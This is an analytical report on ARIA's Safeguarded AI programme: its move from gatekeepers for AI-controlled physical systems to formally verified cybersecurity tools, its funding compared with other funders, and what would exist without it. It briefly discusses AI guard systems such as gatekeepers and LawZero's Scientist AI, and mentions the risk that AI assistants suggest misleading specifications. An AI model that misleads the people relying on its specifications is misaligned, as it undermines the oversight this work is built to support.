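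Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because he now expected AI to change society earlier. Feedback is much faster in information technology than in physical industries. A software team can test a new component within days, while a grid operator would want much longer before trusting a new controller with a city's electricity.

Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the programme's changes, but Dalrymple doesn't mention international agreement in it. She may well be right, but ARIA has given much less evidence for this than for the progress of AI.

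Rapid AI progress doesn't by itself justify ending the physical work. If AI assistants can soon write world models and find certificates cheaply, a team should be able to build a safe grid controller for less money than Dalrymple expected. The case for stopping therefore depends on ARIA's judgements about urgency and politics, which are harder to check than METR's measurements.

### What the second thesis keeps

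The table compares the earlier plan with Ammann's thesis of May 2026.

| | Plan in 2024–25 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper for AI systems that control physical operations | Open-source tools with which AI agents build verified systems |
| Source of the AI | Frontier models retrained by one non-profit | Whatever capable models are available |
| First applications | Energy, supply chains, clinical trials and others | Cybersecurity |
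| Value of a mature application | Billions of pounds | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| Hoped-for influence | An agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | More secure systems, widely used tools and examples that change what engineers attempt |

Much of the mathematics remains. Ammann still wants one language for many kinds of model, with room for both known and unknown probabilities, and she still gives limits on harm, relative to doing nothing, as an example of a specification. She also still lists grids, medical devices and climate models as possible applications, and expects to reach them as the tools improve.

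The biggest technical change is that she designs the tools mainly for AI agents. People usually store proofs as text files and check them one after another. Ammann wants a database in which thousands of agents can work on their own copies of a model and combine the results, and which accepts a change only if a proof comes with it. ("Thousands" is not a target of hers, but she does want proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's.)

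The narrow bridge shows why this might help. Vehicles need at most 20 seconds to cross, and a light turns green only after the other has been red for 30 seconds. Suppose two agents revise the design at the same time:

1. One agent allows for slower traffic by reducing the minimum speed from 5 to 4 metres a second. Crossing now takes up to 25 seconds, which is safe with a 30-second wait.
2. The other agent reduces the wait from 30 to 22 seconds to shorten the queues. This is safe if crossing takes 20 seconds.
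3. Ordinary software for combining text files sees that the agents changed different lines and accepts both changes.
4. The combined design is dangerous, because a vehicle may need 25 seconds and the light waits for only 22.

Ammann's database would reject the combined changes and report the broken rule: the wait must be at least as long as the crossing. An engineer would probably notice this problem herself with two agents and one bridge, but probably not with many agents working on an operating system.

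Ammann also lists unanswered questions, including how far the programme can rely on AI assistants that might suggest misleading specifications. She says the programme will keep checking whether it can assume that frontier models remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, it also lost the planned owner of its software after the programme ends. Under the April 2025 timetable, the infrastructure and interaction teams were to hand their code to the machine-learning non-profit around September 2027. Ammann now asks how to organise maintenance, documentation and a community of contributors. This is one of the more serious consequences of the cancellation, because the programme wants outsiders to build on its work.

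### Why cybersecurity?

Dalrymple's first idea for the new direction was a formally verified firewall, a device that controls which messages may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for some connections that now run over the internet. A verified firewall at each end could protect such a connection without anyone having to replace the old equipment behind it.

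By May 2026, AI had made the problem more urgent. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

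Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann supports this but argues that it leaves attackers with an advantage. A defender has to find every serious flaw, write the repair and get it installed on old systems that may be hard to switch off, while an attacker needs only one set of flaws that work together. A proof lets a defender rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

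Her argument covers what she calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. It leaves out attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's products or measure a chip's physical behaviour. Within these limits the problem suits formal methods, because engineers can in principle describe everything a program may do. They need far less of a world model than they would for a hospital or an electricity grid.

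A proof about a program's source code may still not be enough, because a compiler can introduce errors and the processor may not behave as its manual describes. Ammann therefore wants teams to extend proofs from source code to the processor's instructions and eventually to the circuits. She admits this isn't yet practical in many cases. For instance, manufacturers often describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two engineers can interpret differently.

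Ammann estimates that cyberattacks cost the world trillions of pounds a year, 30–40% of it from pure cyber, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. But that is the value of solving the problem everywhere, and a few verified components would provide only a tiny part of that value. Organisations that are slow to install patches may also be slow to install a new firewall. ARIA tries to address this by judging applicants partly on how they will get their products into use, and by introducing them to infrastructure operators.

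### Blue teams, a red team and eight-week cycles

The cybersecurity call offered £20 million for three to six blue teams and one red team. Each blue team would receive about £2.5–3.5 million and the red team about £2–3 million. The first projects were to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which left time for eight cycles of eight weeks.

In each cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. The red team, which can watch this work throughout, then has a week to try to break the component and report how it tried. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Short cycles let Ammann make the targets harder as AI improves, whereas targets set for two years might soon be too easy.

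The red team is there because a correct proof can rest on an incomplete specification. Suppose a blue team proves that a firewall at a pumping station accepts only messages signed with the control room's secret key. An attacker could record yesterday's signed instruction to open a valve and send it again today. The firewall would accept it, and the proof would still be correct. The blue team could then add a rule that each message works only once.

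One week is a short test, though. The HACMS hackers had six weeks with each vehicle, while ARIA's red team has to attack every blue team's component in the same week. The red team does have AI tools and has already seen how the teams built their components. Surviving that week is a useful check, but a weaker one than the HACMS helicopter passed.

ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. Over eight cycles this could reach £1.6 million, about half the grant. A blue team's computing for eight weeks could cost more than an average theory project received in its first year, if ARIA kept to its limit for theory. The theory grants mostly paid for people to think about mathematics, while much of the new money pays for AI systems to search for proofs.

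By mid-October 2026, ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, at least one more project than it had planned. The average of £2.75 million per project is consistent with the amounts in the call. Ammann had suggested targets such as the boundaries of infrastructure networks, operating systems, the software that runs AI models, and the proof checkers themselves. An error in a proof checker would be especially damaging because it could make false proofs look correct across many projects.

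ARIA kept looking for more blue teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a further round opened on 4 September with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. A team that started in January 2027 would have time for about five cycles.

The programme's published sums are hard to reconcile. ARIA had planned to spend £5.4 million on theory and £14.2 million on infrastructure and interaction. Adding the £18 million that Ammann says went to the tools and the £22 million for cybersecurity brings the total to £59.6 million, slightly more than the £59 million budget, even without the nine applications teams and six sociotechnical teams. ARIA may have spent less than it planned on the tools, used some of the £18 million for cybersecurity, or added money to the programme.

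### A new director and a new home

Dalrymple became technical adviser in early 2026, after ARIA had announced the change to the applications strand. ARIA describes his change of role as his own decision. It says that Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him, so her appointment was largely a continuation. At the time, ARIA expected her to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics, but by May she had made cybersecurity the initial focus and left hardware for later.

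Dalrymple and ARIA's previous chief executive cancelled the machine-learning award before Kathleen Fisher took over, and Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall. There is no sign that Fisher ordered the change, but her experience with HACMS may have helped the new direction once she was in charge.

Bengio's position is less clear, since ARIA had cancelled or redirected both strands he was to focus on. He wasn't on the team list that ARIA published during the cybersecurity call.

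ARIA's team list in late November 2026 didn't include a programme director for Safeguarded AI either. Ammann had held the post during the call. In early December, ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still had a section for "Nora's portfolio" of small, speculative projects, which suggests she still worked for the agency but doesn't show who was running the programme.

Between May and August 2026, the programme also moved from the opportunity space "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes trust as a growing bottleneck and calls for ways to let "humans and machines thrive together". It gives no reason for the move. The old space's web address now leads to the new one, so ARIA seems to have merged the two.

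Safeguarded AI is now in the same space as Scaling Trust, a programme that includes prize competitions for AI systems in hostile environments. The new space also funds research on physical verification, such as markers inside a machine part that prove where it came from. A proof that software is secure fits this theme because it lets a buyer trust a component without trusting its maker. Ammann had earlier worked on safety claims between parties who don't trust each other, which may be another reason for the merger.

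The change of name matters to whether ARIA created a research area. "Mathematics for Safe AI" described a subject that a mathematician could join, while the new title covers almost anything people might need to trust, including DNA and undersea robots. Ammann's thesis also makes little use of the older vocabulary. "Guaranteed safe AI" appears only in the title of the 2024 paper on her reading list, and she mentions the gatekeeper only when she explains what has changed. Outsiders may keep using both terms, but ARIA is no longer doing much to spread them.

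### Did ARIA follow the evidence or leave its area?

ARIA arguably did what a funder with wide discretion should do. Dalrymple learned that AI companies were likely to produce much of what he planned to buy, and he cancelled the strand before spending the £18 million. A funder that had promised the money in 2024 might have felt obliged to carry on. ARIA also left the theory and infrastructure teams' contracts unchanged, so it didn't abandon the researchers it had already brought together.

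The new direction also avoids the strongest objection to the old one, since verifying a firewall doesn't require the model of the human body that Dickson thought nobody could write. But it avoids the objection by taking on an easier and older problem. ARIA's best claim to novelty was the integrated workflow. The machine-learning non-profit was to build the AI for it, and the second phase of applications was to test it in industry. ARIA cancelled both and put much of the money into verified software and proofs found by AI, two areas that already had other funders.

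The cancellations also left untested Dalrymple's original hypothesis that an AI system with a safety guarantee could outperform existing operations in a physical industry. A verified firewall can't show this, because even a successful one is little evidence that a controller proved safe could run a grid profitably. The first-phase teams may still produce useful models and prototypes, but ARIA no longer plans the full products that would have been the main test.

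The case for cancelling the £18 million award is therefore much stronger than the case for giving up the physical demonstrations. A better compromise would have been to fund one or two of those demonstrations, using general-purpose models, alongside the cybersecurity work. Ammann has left open the possibility of another applications call in 2027, but its winners would have less than a year before the programme ends.

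## Who else has paid for such work, and what would exist without ARIA?

When ARIA turned to cybersecurity, it moved towards work that other funders were already paying for. What would exist without ARIA depends on how much those funders spend, which parts of the gatekeeper they pay for, and whether ARIA's grantees could have won funding from them.

### The programme in proportion

Safeguarded AI's £59 million over about three and a half years is roughly £17 million ($23 million) a year, a large sum for AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro cited estimates that the whole world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023. One year of ARIA's programme equals at least 15% of that.

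Other money has become available since then. The nearest British equivalent is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the project and launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, slightly more than ARIA planned to spend on two years of theory.

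In mathematics, the trading firm XTX Markets pays for the AI for Math Fund, which began with $18 million and 29 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026), the non-profit that manages the fund, announced another $13.5 million in March 2026. The fund supports projects that are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario", which is close to ARIA's own rule. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, also gave $10 million in 2025 for the proof language Lean and its library of checked mathematics.

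DARPA has several relevant programmes. One, described in DARPA's *PROVERS*, develops formal methods tools for ordinary software engineers. Engineers now have to rewrite a proof whenever the code or the specification changes, and PROVERS is meant to reduce that work. The defence company BAE Systems has a $6 million PROVERS contract, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024). In expMath, teams develop an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians. CLARA opened in February 2026 for work on AI systems whose reasoning people can formally verify. It offers up to $2 million per award over 24 months, according to Almeida (2026).

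DARPA's total spending on these programmes is hard to establish. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a summary of the American defence budget, places PROVERS and expMath in a budget line that received $293 million in the 2025 financial year. That line also paid for miniature atomic clocks and new materials, among other things, so it gives only a very loose upper limit. The line's request for 2026 is zero, apparently because DARPA has moved the work. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a new line of $360.5 million that takes over earlier basic research.

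The table converts dollars at about $1.36 to the pound, the rate implied by the University of Cambridge's figures for the AI for Math Fund's first $18 million.

| Programme | Amount | Dates | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | £17m |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Grants announced February 2026 | £14m if spent over two years |
| AI for Math Fund | £23m | Rounds in 2025 and 2026 | £8m if spent over three years |
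| Gerko's gift for Lean and its library | £7m | 2025 | – |
| DARPA, PROVERS: the BAE contract | £4.4m | December 2024 | – |
| DARPA, CLARA: each award | Up to £1.5m | From 2026 | Up to £0.7m |
| DARPA: the whole 2025 budget line | £215m | 2025 financial year | £215m |

ARIA's programme is therefore bigger than either of the two funds, but its grants to theorists weren't unusually large. The average grant is about £450,000 in both the Alignment Project and the first round of the AI for Math Fund. If ARIA kept to its planned limit, a theory project received about £160,000 for its first year, so two years at that rate would still be less than either fund's average.

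ARIA's larger awards are more distinctive. The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, and the AI for Math Fund's new round is capped at $1 million, so neither could have given a team £3 million to build and verify part of an operating system. DARPA might have funded such work, but mainly for American military systems.

### Could the grantees have found other money?

The Alignment Project opened more than a year after ARIA's theory call, too late to replace the first theory grants. It funded 60 teams out of over 800 applications from 466 institutions, or about 1 in 13 (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). If all 22 theory teams had applied and done no better than average, one or two would have won grants.

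Kosoy's learning theory for AI safety would have fitted quite well with the winning projects, which include work in mathematics and learning theory. It might have been hard to show how a project on the algebra of string diagrams was connected with alignment.

The Alignment Project isn't fully independent of ARIA either. ARIA is one of more than a dozen organisations supporting it, and Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. Without Safeguarded AI, it might have been smaller or had different priorities. The American programmes are better evidence of what would have happened anyway, because DARPA was paying for formal methods long before ARIA existed. XTX also has an obvious reason of its own to support mathematics.

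Theorists who don't win a grant usually continue their research. Sixteen of the 22 theory projects are led from universities, and without ARIA most of their leaders would have kept their jobs and worked on something close to their earlier research. They would mainly have lost the junior colleague whom the grant could pay for and the quarterly meetings with people from other fields. The six projects outside universities probably depended more on ARIA.

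In verified software, the shortage may be of people as much as money. Forrest Shull, who directs advanced computing and software for the American defence department, says the obstacles to using formal methods include a lack of experts in government and industry and the difficulty of fitting proofs into ordinary software development (Shull 2026, in *Provable Security*). If ARIA's £22 million pays for engineers who would otherwise have verified software for somebody else, it adds much less verification than the sum suggests. AI may ease this shortage, because a blue team can spend about half its grant on computing, and using an AI agent doesn't take it away from another team.

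### AI-found proofs would exist anyway

The case that the work would have happened without ARIA is strongest for AI-found proofs. In July 2024, the month ARIA was due to choose its first theory teams, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes candidate proofs in Lean, which checks them, and learns from the ones that pass. The paper on AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and Ammann includes it in the reading list in her thesis.

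Her list also includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. It breaks a theorem into smaller goals and looks for a proof of each. Suppose the theorem is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The work might go like this:

1. Rewrite n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive numbers.
2. Prove that the product is a multiple of 2, because at least one of any three consecutive numbers is even.
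3. Prove that it is a multiple of 3, because exactly one of them is a multiple of 3.
4. Prove that a multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6.

Each step is much easier to find than the whole proof, and the checker confirms that the steps together prove the theorem. An engineer can split a proof about software in the same way. For a sorting program, one step might show that the output is in order and another that it contains the same items as the input. DARPA's funding notice for that programme, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, lists the search for useful smaller steps as one of two reasons mathematics progresses slowly. Two companies and a military agency, on three continents, have worked on the same problem.

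Another item on Ammann's list, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2025) by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, applies the idea to single answers. A model gives an answer together with evidence that a verifier can check. For example, the answer might be that 6 is the largest number that divides both 30 and 42, and the evidence that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A simple program can confirm this without knowing how the model found the answer.

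Proofs about software are also well funded. The AI for Math Fund's first call covered the "synthesis of verifiable code", according to the announcement *AI for Math Fund*. In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA describes formal methods as its "preferred method" for making software resilient. It had already announced an accelerator to spread these methods, according to the US Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025).

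AI companies also have a commercial reason to make verification cheaper. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If AI agents write software that fast, their users will want a way to check it without reading every line.

The best argument on ARIA's side is that its blue teams attempt something harder than most of this work. Shull proposes a scale of five levels by which American military suppliers could gradually adopt formal methods. Applied to the firewall at a pumping station, it would require roughly the following:

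1. A map of the firewall's parts and how they connect, which a program extracts from the code.
2. A description of every message that the firewall should accept.
3. A certificate of memory safety, meaning that no message can make the firewall overwrite or leak data it shouldn't touch.
4. Mathematical models of the firewall, with proofs of particular properties, such as that it never accepts an unsigned message.
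5. A full specification of what the firewall should do, with proofs that it is secure against a stated kind of attacker.

Many defence programmes could benefit from the lower levels of the scale alone. ARIA's teams aim for the top, use AI to find most of the proofs, and have a red team attack the results every eight weeks. An American programme for weapons and aircraft might take a long time to produce an equivalent for a British water company.

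Without ARIA, some components would probably have come later or not at all, but the ability to make them would have developed at nearly the same speed. This affects how the whole programme should be judged, because ARIA put £22 million, equal to more than a third of the programme's original budget, into cybersecurity, the part of the gatekeeper that other organisations were most willing to pay for.

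### Certificates for learned controllers would exist anyway

Several groups were already researching certificates, with money from several national funders, before ARIA made its first grant. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy released a paper on probabilities below 1 in April 2025, and Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues released theirs in May. Even if ARIA's money made the April paper possible, it brought that advance forward by only about a month.

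American money for related work has also become easier to find. CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which began in 2026, funds research that combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Its largest awards are about £700,000 a year, more than four times the average ARIA planned for a theory project in its first year. CLARA started too late to support the work of 2024 and 2025, but it gives the field a source of funding that doesn't depend on ARIA.

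A field may produce many papers without any of its methods reaching a real machine. Academic groups test their certificates on small examples because they lack the data and engineers for large ones. A funder that paid for a certificate on a working electricity grid would have changed the field, even if many theorists already worked in it. ARIA planned to do roughly this in the second phase of the applications strand, but then cancelled that phase. The first-phase team led by Morstyn and Foerster set out to produce test problems for controlling many small devices on the grid. If other groups adopt them, this part of the programme will have had more effect than its theorems alone would have had.

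Capucci and Myers's rules for joining certificates together are more likely to have depended on ARIA. But other people were already combining the same two subjects, so without ARIA, someone else would probably have produced a similar result a year or two later.

### A common language would have come later, or been smaller

No other funder seems to have set out to build one language for world models, specifications and certificates. DARPA pays for tools that model complex systems, and CLARA is about combining separate components, but neither programme requires a single language that covers differential equations, games, neural networks and two kinds of uncertainty.

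Some related work, however, didn't start with ARIA. The Topos Institute in California develops CatColab, a program in which people can build formal models together and connect models of different kinds. Ammann includes it among the works that inform her thesis. Baez, Osgood and their colleagues had already built software for joining models of epidemics. Applied category theory also had its own conference and journal. Without ARIA, these people would have gone on producing pieces of a common language, and some of the pieces would probably have fitted together.

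ARIA gave researchers a reason to connect subjects whose specialists seldom met. It asked 22 teams to agree on one definition, paid other teams to turn it into software, and required the work to link to safety proofs. A university department can't require this of people who work elsewhere. One could therefore argue that without ARIA the work would probably not exist, rather than exist later or on a smaller scale. That would be right if the teams produce a definition they all use, but ARIA hasn't announced one. So far, without ARIA, we would mostly be missing the attempt to agree on a definition, along with some papers that connect these subjects.

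Another argument is that nobody will need the language. If engineers use 12 kinds of model and want to translate each into every other, they need 12 × 11 = 132 translators. With a common language they need only 24, one into it and one out of it for each kind. This saved a lot of work when people had to write every translator by hand, but it matters much less if AI agents can write 132 translators in an afternoon.

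But a translator is only useful if it preserves the model's meaning. An engineer who turns a model with unknown probabilities into one with known probabilities has to invent the missing numbers, and a proof about the new model may not apply to the old one. Without a common language, somebody therefore has to prove 132 translators correct instead of 24. The engineer also needs rules for how the translated models interact, such as when a storm in one model changes the breakdown rate in another. Cheap AI labour makes a common language less necessary for exchanging models, but combining them safely is still a mathematical problem.

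### The integrated workflow would probably not exist

It doesn't exist with ARIA either, because the agency cancelled the machine-learning award and the industrial tests that were meant to complete it. So the question is whether anyone else would have attempted it.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is the closest in purpose. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could also guard another AI by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high. Griffin names LawZero among the projects that won Alignment Project grants.

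This resembles a gatekeeper but offers a different kind of assurance. For the repair crews, the danger score proved that the chance of a dangerous backlog was at most about 0.00005 within the world model, and anyone could check that limit with a few lines of arithmetic. A Scientist AI might estimate the probability for the same crews at 0.00003. That estimate could be more accurate, and it might even account for the bad winter that the engineers forgot, but the operator would have to trust the network that produced it. LawZero's approach can cover situations for which nobody can write a world model, but it gives up the independent check.

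Other organisations work on single steps of the workflow. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit associated with Tegmark, concentrates on AI-written code with proofs, and Atlas Computing, another non-profit, on tools for writing specifications. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research works on a similar problem. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), which Ammann cites, he says that a "grand challenge" for AI-written code is to turn what a user wants into something a computer can check. All three deal mainly with software, where an engineer can ignore most of the physical world.

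The strongest reason to think somebody else would have tried the whole workflow is that the proposal already had well-known supporters. Dalrymple had published it before ARIA hired him, and Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* before the agency had awarded a grant. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the NSF's $20 million programme on safe learning-enabled systems, so a private donor might have supported a small trial. A trial also becomes cheaper as AI systems get better at writing models and finding proofs.

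Still, none of these supporters had arranged such a trial by 2024, and none of the programmes started since includes one. A trial would need a grid operator or drug company as a partner, teams to study how the public should set the limits on risk, and mathematicians to write the models. Few funders would pay for all of these at once. Without ARIA, the nine applications teams and six sociotechnical teams would probably not have worked on parts of the same plan. The main loss would be their studies, including HASH's interviews about pharmaceutical supply chains.

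### Is anybody else adopting the approach?

The name "guaranteed safe AI" has had some use outside ARIA. Horizon Omega, a non-profit in Montreal, has run a series of online talks called the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, which gives the area a recurring meeting that ARIA didn't set up. This is modest evidence, because an online seminar costs little and the same people might have attended talks on verified AI under another title.

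The large funders that have entered the field since 2024 haven't taken up the name. DARPA uses the terms "formal methods" and "resilient software", and the AI Security Institute uses "alignment". CLARA comes close to the approach, but it continues American work that began with HACMS and Assured Autonomy, and its organisers didn't need ARIA to think of combining learning with formal reasoning. If other funders adopt the substance without the name, researchers can still make careers of it, but it becomes harder for newcomers to find the area and for ARIA to claim credit for it.

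### Who will pay the theorists after ARIA?

The theory teams' second year was due to end in September 2026, and a category theorist whose ARIA grant ended then would probably have found the two nearest funds closed. In February the government had promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now has a notice that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. The AI for Math Fund's second round closed on 30 March.

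This may be a gap between calls rather than a lack of interest. The Alignment Project attracted far more good applicants than it could fund, and its supporters include several rich companies. But it shows how quickly a promised source of money can disappear, and it weakens the argument that the theorists could easily have done without ARIA. Some will manage, such as the developers of the software for programs with unknown probabilities, which had three funders besides ARIA, including the European Research Council.

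The verified software teams have better prospects. The Senate's armed services committee told the American defence department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into everyday use, and Shull presented a draft in May 2026. DARPA's pilot projects run until 2028, a year after ARIA's programme ends. Shull reports more than 20 cases of military programmes adopting DARPA's formal methods technology. He also reports that a 2025 assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule.

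The same strategy also shows how slow adoption has been. Fisher and colleagues published the results of HACMS in 2017, and nine years later the department is still asking companies what stops them from using such methods. Shull names several obstacles besides the lack of experts: managers believe that proofs cost too much and take too long, the department's policies don't reward suppliers for providing them, and the tools don't fit easily with those that programmers already use. ARIA's first blue teams have 15 months, and they may finish with verified components that work well but still have trouble finding customers.

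ARIA lets the applications teams keep some of their work private, and Ammann expects that selling it could attract investment and bring it into use. A company with paying customers can keep operating after its grant ends. The teams building the mathematical tools are less likely to support themselves this way, because ARIA requires them to release their software under open licences.

### Who will look after the tools?

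Open licences let anyone continue the work but provide no incentive to maintain it, which requires repairing faults, updating the documentation and deciding which changes to accept. ARIA has had no planned owner for the code since it cancelled the machine-learning non-profit, and Ammann still listed ownership as an open question in May 2026.

Lean's library of checked theorems grew so fast that volunteers could no longer review all the contributions, and part of Gerko's $10 million funds an initiative that hires professional reviewers. So even a very successful open-source project may need several million pounds to stay reliable.

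It also suggests that such money arrives after a tool is widely used. Gerko paid to maintain something that thousands of people were already using, and that companies such as Google DeepMind had made famous by training AI systems on it. ARIA's tools have to gain users first. Their builders do have an advantage over the early Lean volunteers, because AI agents can now do part of the work of moving old models and proofs into a new system.

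HASH might maintain some of the tools, since it has its own business and leads the interaction strand, and Topos might maintain others that are close to its existing work. A larger organisation might adopt the whole collection if it proves useful in the cybersecurity projects. ARIA would have to arrange any handover before the infrastructure grants end in 2027, while the people who wrote the code are still being paid to explain it.
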